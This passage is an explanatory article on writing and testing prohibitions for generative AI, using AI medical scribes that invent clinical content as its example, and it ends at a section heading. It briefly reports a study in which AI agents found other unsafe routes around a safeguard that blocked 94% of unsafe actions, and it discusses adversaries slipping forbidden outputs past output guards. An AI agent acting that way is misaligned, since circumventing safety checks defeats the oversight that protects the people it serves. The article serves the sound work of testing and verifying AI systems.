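# Specifying and testing what generative AI systems must never output

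## Why it is hard to test that a system never says something

Generative AI systems produce text, images or sound from an input. Most of what people ask of them is positive, such as transcribing a recording or summarising a letter. Negative requirements name outputs that a system must not produce. For example, a transcriber must write nothing when nobody speaks, and a summary must not add facts to the letter. Ordinary software has always had negative requirements (a program must not crash, a bank's website must not show one customer another's balance), and engineers have ways of testing them. These methods only partly carry over to generative systems, because of how the systems produce text and because testers usually know little about what the right text would have been.

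### A tool that writes clinical notes

An AI scribe, for example, is a tool that records a medical consultation and writes the clinical note. LITFL's *AI Scribes for Clinical Practice*, a guide for doctors, describes two steps. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript, and a large language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how text tends to continue) turns the transcript into a structured note for the clinician to review.

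The tool has two negative requirements. Under the source requirement, the note must contain nothing that the recording does not support, such as a diagnosis nobody mentioned or a dose nobody stated. Text that breaks this requirement is unsupported content, which much of the literature calls hallucination. Under the empty-input requirement, a recording without speech must yield no note, or only a statement that there was nothing to write up. If a doctor starts the recorder and leaves the room, the tool receives a null input, meaning one that lacks the material the task needs.

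AI scribes break the source requirement often enough for a modest trial to detect it. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used one and graded 356 of its draft notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that the physicians found made-up content in 41 notes (11.5%). In nine of those, they rated it a serious or imminent risk to the patient if left uncorrected. The errors included a history of osteoporosis without supporting evidence and a false statement that the patient had diabetes. Physicians may not always review the drafts, either, since they left 143 of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged.

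The 11.5% figure is uncertain because the physicians judged notes from their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later. They could have missed a plausible invention, or counted a true remark as invented because they had forgotten it.

### Text drawn from a probability distribution

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and whatever text it has produced so far. The software draws one token, appends it and repeats. For an input x, the probability of a whole output y is therefore a product over its tokens:

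p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Training fixes how these probabilities depend on the input. The usual formula for them never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in principle any sentence could appear in any note. Developers can cut off the unlikely tokens or always take the most likely one. That narrows the range of outputs but doesn't exclude invented sentences, which can also be likely. For example, clinical notes very often include a statement that the patient has no allergies, so that statement can be a likely output even when the input doesn't support it.

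The model also accepts almost any input. A payroll program stops with an error if it receives a photograph, but an AI scribe accepts an hour of audio from an empty room as a valid file and computes next-token probabilities as usual. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, produces text with a language model conditioned on audio. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains that when the acoustic evidence is weak, Whisper falls back on patterns learned in training and produces fluent text. This is why one version produced words on 61.9% of a small set of clips of room tone. Zolkepli considers this worse than an error message because no later stage of the system can distinguish the invented sentence from a real one.

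Whisper also made the problem widely known. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews through OpenAI's service in spring 2023 and compared the results with human transcripts. Some of the interviewees had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a control group. About 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these transcripts, 38% included something harmful: violence, made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or typical closing lines from online videos, such as "thanks for watching" or a web address.

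The researchers looked for invented text by comparing Whisper's April and May transcripts of the same audio. The real words stayed nearly the same between runs, while the invented ones changed. For example, one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but the April transcript added softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript added sticks dipped in egg wash. The researchers therefore selected segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the human version, then reviewed these by hand, which left 187 segments. This method misses any invention that appears identically in both transcripts, and the researchers say their count is probably too low. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia, whose recordings contain longer stretches without speech, than for the control group (1.7% of segments against 1.2%), as one would expect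 if the model relies more on learned patterns when the audio provides less evidence.

### Who says what the right note is?

Testing a program means running it and judging the result. Whatever judges the result is called the test oracle, a term that goes back to William Howden's work of 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a function that takes what the tester did to the system and how the system responded, and returns true or false. The function may be partial, meaning that it gives no verdict in some cases. For a program that squares its input i, the oracle checks that the output equals i². The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong when no such check is available. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 article *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* calls a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists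 for it, or if the right output can be worked out in theory but is too hard to work out in practice.

A scribe belongs in Weyuker's class, and one ordinary consultation is enough to see why. A woman tells her doctor that her left knee has hurt for two weeks, since she started running. She has not fallen, and ibuprofen helps. The doctor examines the knee, remarks that there is no swelling, advises two weeks without running and asks her to return if it is no better. Suppose a tester writes down this expected note:

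The patient has had left knee pain for two weeks, since starting running. They did not fall, and there is no swelling. Ibuprofen helps. The plan is to rest from running for two weeks and return if the knee is no better.

The scribe might instead produce: "Two-week history of left knee pain, onset with running, relieved by ibuprofen. Plan: a fortnight off running, review if it persists." Many doctors would sign that. It doesn't mention that there was no fall and no swelling, and whether those details can be left out is a clinical judgement. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, distinguishes transcription, which has to be faithful to the speech, from note-writing, which requires somebody to decide what is relevant and what can safely be omitted.

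Or the scribe might reproduce the expected note word for word and add "No known drug allergies." Nobody mentioned allergies.

Word error rate, the standard measure for transcripts, counts the substituted, inserted and deleted words and divides by the length of the reference. The reference here is the expected note, which has 25 words. The good alternative differs from it by 21 changes and scores 84%, while the note with the invented allergy statement differs by four and scores 16%. Lower scores are better, so the measure ranks the dangerous note far ahead of the good one.

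A longer list of expected notes would help less than one might hope, because there is no natural limit to how the wording can vary. Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs reliable?*, found that language models vary the wording of their clinical notes while keeping the meaning consistent. Even for transcription, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, show five defensible ways to write down one sentence from a speaker with aphasia, depending on how fillers, fragments and repetitions are handled. They too warn that word error rate is a poor measure of invented passages. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, adds that human labellers may not even agree on what a correct output looks like.

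Barr and colleagues define terms that describe what went wrong in the knee example. They imagine a perfect oracle, the ground truth, and call a real oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Exact comparison with a good expected note is sound but far from complete. A check for unsupported content, if used to judge the note as a whole, is complete but not sound. It accepts every right note, since a right note invents nothing, but it also accepts a blank page.

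### One bad output refutes, good outputs do not prove

For the source requirement alone, though, that check is all a tester needs. A prohibition is easier to work with here than a full specification, because nobody has to list the acceptable notes about the knee, settle how much detail a doctor wants or choose between "fortnight" and "two weeks". The requirement is that no note the tool can produce from any recording contains unsupported content, so a single offending note shows that the tool fails it. The tester still has to be right about that note, and the checker, the person or program that judges whether an output breaks the requirement, can make mistakes.

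A forbidden output disproves the claim that a system never produces it, whether it occurs in testing or in real use. When Ontario was procuring AI scribes, evaluators noted inaccuracies, including invented information, in notes from most of the vendors that won approval, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026) reports that nine of the 20 approved systems invented information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed. The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that this had happened in testing and not in medical appointments, according to HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. His reply addresses harm to patients, but a system that invents a treatment in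 a test still fails a requirement never to invent one.

Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that "program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and trying them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. There are far more possible recordings. One second of audio, stored as 16,000 samples of 16 bits, can take 2²⁵⁶⁰⁰⁰ different values.

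Dijkstra's 1969 working paper *Structured programming* also gives a way around this problem, which is to prove the program correct from its text instead of treating it as a black box. A language model has no comparable text to reason from. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and nobody wrote any of them to express a rule such as "do not invent allergies".

Software engineers sometimes qualify the dictum. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a test does prove the absence of bugs for the inputs it covers. This is fair for a conventional program that gives the same output every time, but not for a system that samples its text. The 187 segments on which Koenecke and colleagues confirmed inventions gave 374 transcripts over two runs, and 312 of these contained inventions. So 62 segments, a third of them, failed once and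 passed once, although the researchers had left the service's randomness setting at zero, where repeated runs ought to agree closely. A tester who ran each of those 62 segments once could have recorded a pass on any of them.

In the same study, the researchers sent the 187 segments to speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI and found no comparable inventions. They concluded that the problem was for the time being specific to OpenAI, but the test doesn't support this, because they had chosen those segments for Whisper's failures. The other services may fail on other segments among the 13,140, or on audio outside them. Whisper's failures also changed after an update. In December 2023 it still failed on 12 of the 187 segments, and in a random sample of 250 segments it produced one invention that had not appeared in either earlier run.

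The prohibition is even harder to keep in longer outputs. Dijkstra observed that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly pᴺ. The same reasoning applies to the sentences in a clinical note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from generated notes and found a hallucination rate of 1.47%. If sentences failed independently, a 20-sentence note would have no hallucinations with probability 0.9853²⁰, or about 0.74, so roughly one note in four would contain at least one. The real share may well be lower because hallucinations probably cluster, but a very low rate per sentence can still leave a non-negligible risk for each patient.

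Testing can therefore produce either a counterexample or some evidence that counterexamples are rare, and how much evidence a run of clean outputs provides is a statistical question. Three testing traditions are relevant. Conventional negative testing feeds a program invalid or unexpected input to check that it rejects or handles the input as specified. For the scribe, the nearest equivalent is a silent recording, one of the few inputs for which the correct output is known in advance. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998 as an answer to the oracle problem, checks whether the outputs for related inputs are related as they should be. It suits language models because, as *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) observes, new text to test on is abundant but judging the output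 takes a lot of effort. In adversarial input generation, people or programs search for inputs that make a system break a requirement.

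## Writing a prohibition that can be checked

All of these testing traditions need a requirement precise enough that someone can look at one output and tell whether it breaks the rule. "The scribe must not hallucinate" is too vague. Two careful doctors could disagree about whether writing "hypertension" is a hallucination when the patient said "my blood pressure runs high", and neither could tell from the rule whether one bad note in a million would be a breach.

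### The forbidden outputs for each input

Let x stand for an input and y for an output. For each input x, let B(x) be the set of outputs that the requirement forbids on that input. The strict form of a negative requirement is then:

for every input x in scope, and every output y that the system can produce on x: y ∉ B(x)

The symbol ∉ means "is not a member of". Under the source requirement, x is a recording, and B(x) contains every note with at least one statement that the recording doesn't support. A later section covers what counts as support. The forbidden set changes with the input. A note containing "No known drug allergies" is in B(x) for the knee consultation, where nobody mentioned allergies, but the same statement is allowed for a consultation in which the patient says she has none. A list of banned phrases therefore can't express the source requirement.

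The scope of the empty-input requirement is null inputs only, and the allowed outputs are easier to list than the prohibited ones. If the tool may return either a blank note or the sentence "No speech was recorded", then B(x) is every other output. Checking an output takes a simple string comparison. Defining the scope is harder because somebody has to decide whether a recording of a cough, or of a radio in the next room, is a null input.

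Requirements that compare several outputs need a different form and belong to metamorphic testing. An example is a rule that two recordings of the same conversation must produce equivalent notes.

The strict form is a claim about every input and every output, so one counterexample refutes it. In logic, a claim that every candidate passes some mechanical check is a Π1 statement. Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that when the candidates are unlimited, no finite list of passed tests establishes such a claim, so it needs a proof. They also show that cleverer searching doesn't remove the difficulty. Their example is a program that tries a limited number of ways to break into other software and then reports that none exist. However good its guesses are, it will be wrong about infinitely many breakable programs.

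That result does not apply when searching up to a known limit covers every case. A scribe with a maximum recording length and a maximum note length has finitely many possible inputs and outputs, so exhaustive testing is possible in principle, but in practice there are far too many possible recordings to try.

### Safety, liveness and the silent scribe

Computer scientists have studied prohibitions of this kind since the 1970s. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divided the properties that one might prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In one example, a program puts messages into a buffer of limited size while another takes them out. The safety property is that the first never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one.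 *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) describes the same distinction as one between what a program is allowed to do and what it must eventually do.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the exact definitions that are now standard. They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states σ (if the program stops, its last state repeats for ever) and a property P as a set of such runs. Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ. Then:

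P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

P is a liveness property if, for every finite beginning α, there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P

A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens afterward can repair it, unlike with a liveness property, where what the property requires could still happen later.

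The source requirement is a safety property in this sense. Suppose the scribe has written "There is a history of diabetes". The note may still be sound, because the next words could be "in the patient's mother", which the recording might support. If the scribe ends the sentence there, the note contains an unsupported statement, and nothing it writes later changes that. A tester can therefore use a finished note as proof of failure. "The tool will eventually deliver a note" is a liveness property, which a tester cannot disprove by waiting, because the note could still arrive later.

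A system that does nothing satisfies ordinary prohibitions, but it can violate a safety property in the formal sense. The newsletter Computer Things is therefore too broad in saying that such a system satisfies all safety properties. "The tool delivers a note within two minutes" is formally a safety property, because a missed deadline cannot be repaired later, and an idle tool violates it. Alpern and Schneider also count "the value of x differs in any two successive states" as a safety property, and a stalled program violates that too.

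A system that always outputs nothing satisfies a prohibition exactly when the empty output lies outside the forbidden set B(x) for every x in scope. Both of the scribe's requirements meet this condition. A blank page contains no statements, so it contains no unsupported ones, and a blank page is a correct response to a silent recording. A scribe that returns a blank page after every consultation therefore never violates either requirement, and one that writes only "Knee pain." does nearly as well.

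A prohibition therefore needs to be paired with a requirement that the output contain something specific. Alpern and Schneider proved more generally that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their example is total correctness, which combines partial correctness (if the program stops, its answer is right) with termination (it does stop). For the scribe, the safety property is that any note it writes invents nothing, and the liveness property is that it writes a note containing the patient's complaint and the plan. Testers have to check both on the same version of the tool with the same settings. Otherwise a vendor could pass the first test with a configuration that writes little and the second with one that writes more.

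Some researchers combine the two in one number. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of research on language models that carry out tasks with software tools, recommend the safe success rate:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly and without a violation ÷ all tasks

A system that outputs nothing has zero violations. In one study, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The 94% figure alone would have made the safeguard look like a success. This is a single study of transaction-handling agents, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other systems.

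### From "never" to a rate

A language model that gives every token some probability can't meet the strict form on its own, if B(x) contains any finished output at all. The argument takes two lines:

p(y | x) > 0 for any y in B(x), since it is a product of token probabilities that are all above zero

so y is an output that the system can produce on x, and the requirement fails

The developer can either truncate the sampling so that every member of B(x) has at least one factor of zero, or put a filter behind the model to catch any forbidden text it produces. Truncation probably won't be enough, because forbidden text such as the allergy statement can be likely.

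A probability above zero may still be too small to matter. If the chance of a forbidden output is one in a million per note, a million notes will include at least one with a probability of about 63%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the output says and who reads it. A workable requirement therefore names a rate:

P( y ∈ B(x) ) ≤ ε, where x comes from the input distribution D and y is the system's output on x

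The left-hand side is the violation rate, and ε is the highest rate the buyer will tolerate. Nobody can observe the violation rate directly, so the requirement also needs a confidence level. At 95% confidence, a system whose true rate exceeds ε must have at most a 5% chance of passing the test procedure. The section on what it means when no test fails covers how many recordings this takes.

The choice of D can decide whether a tool passes. Suppose one recording in 500 is silent, and a scribe invents a complete consultation for each silent recording. Those failures produce a violation rate of 0.2% over all recordings, so the tool could pass a limit of 0.5% while breaking the empty-input requirement every time. That requirement needs its own distribution, containing only null inputs. So does any group of patients whose recordings are few and unusual, such as people with aphasia, for whom Whisper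 invented text more often than for the control group.

### When a filter can be perfect

A filter seems to make an absolute prohibition possible again. The model may produce any output, and a second program, often called a guardrail, stops the forbidden ones before anyone sees them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out when such a program can be free of errors.

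In their model, a generator is a program that takes a prompt and a random seed and returns a finite string. The generator is full if every finite string is a possible output for some prompt and seed. A policy B is a set of forbidden strings. A guard is a program that reads the prompt and the output and blocks the output or passes it. The guard is sound if it blocks everything forbidden, permissive if it passes everything permitted, and exact if it does both. Sound and permissive correspond to Barr and colleagues' "sound" and "complete" for test oracles. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and a guard that passes everything is permissive.

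The theorem is that an exact guard exists for a full generator if and only if the policy is decidable. A set is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether any given string belongs to the set.

One direction of the proof is immediate. If such an algorithm exists, the guard can run it and block accordingly.

For the other direction, suppose that an exact guard exists and someone wants to know whether a string w is forbidden. The guard needs a prompt as well as an output, so they first run the generator on one pair of prompt and seed after another, in a fixed order that covers all pairs, until it produces w. The search must end because a full generator produces every string for some prompt and seed. They then give the guard w and the prompt that produced it. Since w is a real output for that prompt, the exact guard classifies it correctly. This procedure works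 for any w, so it is an algorithm that decides the policy.

If the policy is undecidable, every guard errs on infinitely many strings. If a guard erred on only finitely many, a lookup table could correct them, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible. A guard that blocks every forbidden string must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Undecidable policies are easy to find for models that write code. One example is the rule "never output a program that deletes files". A program might delete files only after some other computation finishes. To judge it correctly, the guard would have to determine whether that computation ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that their results follow from such classical theorems and that several are close to known ones.

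Other policies allow an exact guard. A simple program can check an output against a list of banned phrases in one pass and give the right verdict every time. It can also use a little context, for instance by blocking "diabetes" unless the next word is "screening". Rules about actions can also be enforced exactly if software checks every action before it happens and can stop it. For example, a records system can enforce "Never file a note in the patient's record before the clinician approves it" by refusing the command.

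An exact guard also exists whenever the outputs have a maximum length, because the set of forbidden outputs is then finite and a finite table can list it. Every scribe in use has such a limit, so the theorem does not rule out a perfect filter for any of them. But knowing that the table exists does not give a developer a way to fill it in. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take a maximum length and produce the corresponding guard.

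The main obstacle for the source requirement is probably defining it exactly, not undecidability. The theorem applies to a policy that is already defined as an exact set. "Statements that the recording does not support" becomes such a set only after somebody has settled the hypertension question and many others like it.

The theorem also puts no lower bound on a guard's average error, because it counts strings, and infinitely many strings can have a tiny total probability. Amer and colleagues show this with a short construction. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small number δ > 0, there is a finite set of strings with a total probability above 1 − δ. A guard that passes only the permitted strings in this set never lets anything forbidden through, and it blocks a permitted output with a probability below δ. The theorem is therefore compatible with a guard that errs once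 in a billion outputs.

A low average error rate is weak protection against someone looking for inputs that make the guard fail. If one use in 1,000 comes from an adversary who gets a forbidden output past the guard half the time, then one use in 2,000 results in a forbidden output, whatever the guard's average error in ordinary use.

Amer and colleagues therefore advise against writing "never output X" when the meaning or effect of a text determines whether it counts as X. They say the requirement should instead state how many errors are acceptable, in what kind of use, and against what sort of adversary, and the policy should say who reviews the cases that the guard gets wrong. This advice is sensible, although one of their reasons is too strong. A guard that blocks everything meets the requirement "never output X" exactly, contrary to their claim that inspecting outputs can't do so. But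 for an undecidable policy and a full generator, no guard can meet that requirement while letting every permitted output through.

### What engineers say about "shall not"

The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without mathematics. It tells engineers to avoid the word "not" because it implies "not ever", which nobody can verify in a finite time. It also advises stating what a system should do, because the number of things it should not do is very large. A separate rule warns against absolutes such as "all", "always" and "never". The guide calls unachievable demands such as 100% reliability a waste of time at best, and at worst a cause of needlessly expensive designs.

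NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist in the agency's systems engineering handbook, likewise calls for requirements to be stated positively instead of as "shall not". It also calls for tolerances on performance values and warns against unverifiable words such as "safe", "adequate" and "robust". Another item checks whether the engineers have considered undesired events and specified the required response to each.

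INCOSE rewrites "The system shall not fail" as a requirement for availability of at least 95%, or for a stated mean time between failures. It replaces "The system shall not contain mercury" with a requirement that limits the exposure of anyone in contact with the system to 0.025 milligrams of metallic mercury per cubic metre over eight hours. Verifying that the system contained no mercury would have required an instrument of infinite precision, and the writer may have been worried about toxic materials in general.

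Both new versions can be verified, but they permit things the old ones ruled out. A system with 95% availability can be down for 18 days a year. A device containing a lot of well-sealed mercury could pass the exposure limit. Rewriting a prohibition is therefore partly a decision about what to accept, and the people who will bear the consequences should see the new wording before the testers do.

Rewording a prohibition as a positive statement does little by itself to make it testable. "The note shall contain only statements that the recording supports" forbids exactly what the source requirement forbids and is just as hard to verify. INCOSE's versions are testable because they include a number. The guide also allows "not" when the requirement can be verified unambiguously. For example, "The system shall not be red" is acceptable once the writer has said which shades count as red. By that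 standard, the empty-input requirement could keep its "not" for any recording that everyone agrees is silent.

In *A Fuzzing-Based Framework for Automated Ethical Risk Detection in Large Language Models*, Vasconcelos and Canedo tried to turn 11 ethical risks into tests with fixed pass marks, and succeeded for six. They set the other five aside because these had no objective right answer, or depended on how an organisation is run or on how users perceive an explanation. One of the six tests gives a model two prompts that differ only in a protected attribute such as gender. The model fails if the similarity of its two answers is below 0.80 or their tone differs too much.

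The 0.80 threshold comes from a rule in American employment law about the rates at which employers select people from different groups, not about how similar two texts are. Half of the pairs in this test scored 0.8039 or less, so a slightly different threshold could have changed many verdicts. The procedure always gives the same verdict on the same answers, but that verdict can still be wrong.

### "The scribe must not hallucinate", rewritten

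The table restates the vague prohibition so that a clinic could test it. The figures are examples, and a real clinic would have to choose its own.

| Field | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope of inputs | Recordings of consultations in English between one clinician and one adult patient, 2 to 40 minutes long, picked at random from the clinic's last three months. Nobody in the recording is trying to mislead the tool. |
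| Forbidden content | Any statement about symptoms, history, medication, allergies, examination, diagnosis or plan that the recording does not support. |
| Permitted inference | Medical terms for lay words with the same meaning, and dates or durations that follow by arithmetic from what someone said. No diagnosis that nobody stated, and no "absent" or "normal" for something that nobody mentioned. |
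| Required response instead | If the recording has nothing for a heading in the note, the tool writes "Not discussed" under it. |
| Tolerated rate | At most 1% of notes contain any forbidden statement, and at most 0.1% contain one about medication or allergies, each at 95% confidence. |
| Checker | Two clinicians compare each note with the recording, working separately, and a third settles disagreements. Beforehand they must find at least 95% of the false statements that the clinic has planted in a set of trial notes, and wrongly flag at most one clean note in 2,000. |

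The scope excludes silent recordings, which need their own requirement, and people who try to trick the tool. A clinic worried about a patient dictating false instructions to the scribe should add a requirement that specifies what such a person knows and how many attempts they get.

The limit of 1% is far below the 11.5% that the physicians at Davis found, though it may still look lax, since a clinic with 200 consultations a day would get about two notes a day with invented content. INCOSE would ask whether any product can meet the limit. If none can, the clinic may have to relax the limit and have a clinician check every note, or do without a scribe.

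The last two fields depend on each other. If the checkers wrongly flag 2% of clean notes, a scribe that never invents anything will show a violation rate of about 2% and fail the 1% limit. If they miss half of the bad notes, a scribe with a true rate of 2% will appear to meet it. The checkers are allowed only one false alarm in 2,000 notes because the limit on medication and allergies is 0.1%. With twice as many false alarms, a flawless scribe could reach that limit through the checkers' mistakes alone. Few human checkers are likely to be that accurate, so a clinic that wants such a low limit may need a second review of every flagged note. The checkers work from the recording, whereas the Davis physicians worked from memory.

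The wording needs testing before anyone relies on it, and it is risky to leave this to a language model. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated plain descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A simple test is to apply the requirement to a few invented notes and check whether the verdicts are the ones the clinic wants.

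For the knee consultation, "Two-week history of left knee pain" passes, because it only rephrases what the patient said. "No known drug allergies" fails, and the tool should have written "Not discussed" under allergies. "Runner's knee" also fails, because the doctor didn't state a diagnosis, even though many doctors would make that one from the same conversation. A clinic that wants its scribe to suggest diagnoses would have to change the third field and add a rule for telling a reasonable suggestion from an invention.

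A scribe that writes "Not discussed" under every heading breaks none of these rules, so the clinic also needs a positive requirement for the same recordings. It could require at least 95% of notes to contain the patient's main complaint, every medication mentioned, with any stated dose, and the agreed plan. The knee note would need to include the pain, the ibuprofen, the two weeks without running and the advice to return.

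The requirement for silent recordings can follow NASA's advice to specify the response to an undesired event: "When the recording contains no speech, the tool shall return the message 'No speech was recorded' and no other text." A program can check this by comparing the output with that message. The clinic still has to say whether a muffled voice from the corridor counts as speech.

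## Negative testing in conventional software, and what carries over

Software testers have long checked how a program handles input it cannot use, and they call this negative testing. They don't fully agree on what makes a test negative. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies testers, defines negative testing as using a program in ways its makers did not intend. *Supplementary Results of a Comparative Syntactic and Semantic Study of Terms* (Olsina, Lew and Tebes, 2022) reproduces this definition from the board's 2021 glossary, which gives "invalid testing" and "dirty testing" as synonyms. The paper also lists the terms in the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, the international standard for testing concepts, and negative testing is not among them.

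ISTQB defines negative testing by how the tester uses the program. OpenSSF's *Negative Testing* (2025), a glossary entry from a foundation for open-source security, also covers results, and includes checking that what should not happen does not happen. In one of its examples, a user must not be able to delete another user's object. Only the result is forbidden in such a test, since the request can be well formed and the program may routinely handle the same request from the object's owner.

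A silent recording is a negative test of the AI scribe under both definitions. The knee consultation is a negative test only under OpenSSF's definition, because the tester uses the tool as intended and checks that no allergy statement appears. Most conventional methods deal with misuse. That is a serious limitation here, since the physicians at Davis found made-up content in notes from ordinary visits.

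### Choosing inputs that a program should refuse

The tester begins by dividing the possible inputs into classes of values that the program should process in the same way. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus for its entry-level certificate, calls these classes equivalence partitions. The theory is that if one value in a partition reveals a defect, any other value in it would reveal the same one, so one test per partition is enough.

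Suppose the scribe's registration screen asks for the patient's age and accepts whole numbers from 18 to 120. Those numbers form the valid partition. The invalid partitions include numbers below 18, numbers above 120, words such as "forty", text far too long for the field, and an empty field. The age may also be missing from the data the screen sends. (Programmers call this a null value. The term is narrower than "null input", which also covers complete files such as silent audio.) The specification states a response for each invalid partition, such as showing "Enter an age from 18 to 120" and saving nothing. The tester tries one value from each and checks that the error message appears and that the program has saved nothing.

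The next values to test are the boundaries, here 17, 18, 120 and 121, because programmers often misplace the edges of a range. ISTQB describes a simpler method that tests each boundary value and its nearest neighbour in the adjacent partition, and a stricter one that tests each boundary value and its neighbours on both sides. Suppose a programmer wrote "x = 10" instead of "x ≤ 10". The program behaves correctly at 10 and 11, so the simpler method misses the mistake, but the stricter one finds it by also testing 9. Both methods need ordered values, such as ages, so they can't be used for languages.

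Testers measure coverage as the number of partitions they have tried divided by the number they have identified, so 100% coverage means only that they have tried every partition identified. The number identified depends on the tester's imagination. The 2013 standard, as Olsina and colleagues reproduce it, includes a note that identifying partitions is often subjective, especially among invalid inputs, and that a definitive count could be impossible.

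ISTQB also points out that teams use the word "invalid" in two ways. Some call a value invalid if the program should ignore or reject it, others if the specification doesn't define how to process it. An age of 17 is invalid only in the first sense, because the specification defines what should happen. If the specification doesn't cover an input, the tester has no expected result to compare the output with.

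### Random input and the implicit oracle

Fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of random data, doesn't require testers to specify expected results. It began when Miller, Fredriksen or So was working from home during a storm, and rain made the telephone line so noisy that stray characters crashed basic programs on the computer at the other end. For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), the three wrote a program called fuzz that generated random characters, and fed up to 100,000 at a time to 88 standard programs, including editors, compilers and a mail program. They recorded whether each program crashed, hung or finished normally. On the six versions of UNIX for which they give full results, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. One of the bugs came from a programming practice that the Internet worm of 1988 had also exploited.

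A crash is wrong whatever the input, so testers can check whether an equation formatter crashes on 100,000 random characters without working out what it should print. Barr and colleagues call this kind of check an implicit oracle because it relies on knowledge that applies to almost any program, not on a specification. It is easy to automate and allows fair comparisons between products. The UW-Madison research group's project page, *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, lists further studies of Windows NT in 2000, Mac OS X in 2006 and command-line programs in 2020.

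The implicit oracle cannot detect a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues did not assess the output of a program that finished normally. UW-Madison explains that, under their rule, a program need not respond sensibly and may even exit quietly. A calculator that answered every input with 7 would pass. The oracle also misses some programming errors, because an error that crashes a program on one machine may not crash it on another.

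If a tester gives the scribe ten minutes of static and it writes a fluent note about chest pain, the run counts as a success. If it crashes, the run counts as a failure, though a crash is much safer for the patient than an invented note. A scribe that returns a blank page after every consultation also passes.

The conventional idea of robustness has the same problem. ISTQB's glossary defines error tolerance as the degree to which a system can continue normal operation despite erroneous input. A scribe's normal operation is writing notes, so one that produced a complete, well-organised note from a ruined recording would score highly on this definition, even though the source requirement forbids such a note.

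There are a few implicit checks for generated text. A transcript that repeats one phrase until it reaches the length limit is almost certainly wrong, and so is a 200-word transcript of a ten-second recording, since nobody speaks that fast. A tester can run both checks without knowing what anyone said, but they catch only crude failures. Both would miss a short invented statement such as "No known drug allergies."

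### Unintended behaviour in aircraft software

Safety-critical industries go further and look for behaviour that no one specified. DO-178C, the standard aviation authorities use in approving aircraft software, calls for two sets of tests based on the requirements. Normal-range tests use ordinary inputs, while robustness tests use abnormal ones, such as out-of-range values, corrupted incoming data, start-up under abnormal conditions, and state changes that the requirements don't allow.

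For the more critical software, the developers must also measure which parts of the code these tests have run, and explain any part that never ran. A test or a requirement may be missing. If the code serves no requirement, the developers remove it. If they have deliberately switched it off for this aircraft, they must show that it cannot run by accident. This lets them search for unintended functions without guessing which input would trigger them.

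Code coverage analysis depends on a link between pieces of code and pieces of behaviour, which a language model lacks. The program that runs the model performs much the same arithmetic for every note, so a single consultation may exercise nearly all of its code, and no particular lines produce allergy statements. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020), an international guide to testing AI, covers six alternative coverage measures for neural networks. One of them, neuron coverage, is based on how many of the network's units become active during testing. But an inactive unit doesn't correspond to a missing requirement, so developers who find one have nothing definite to explain or remove.

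### Five negative tests for the scribe

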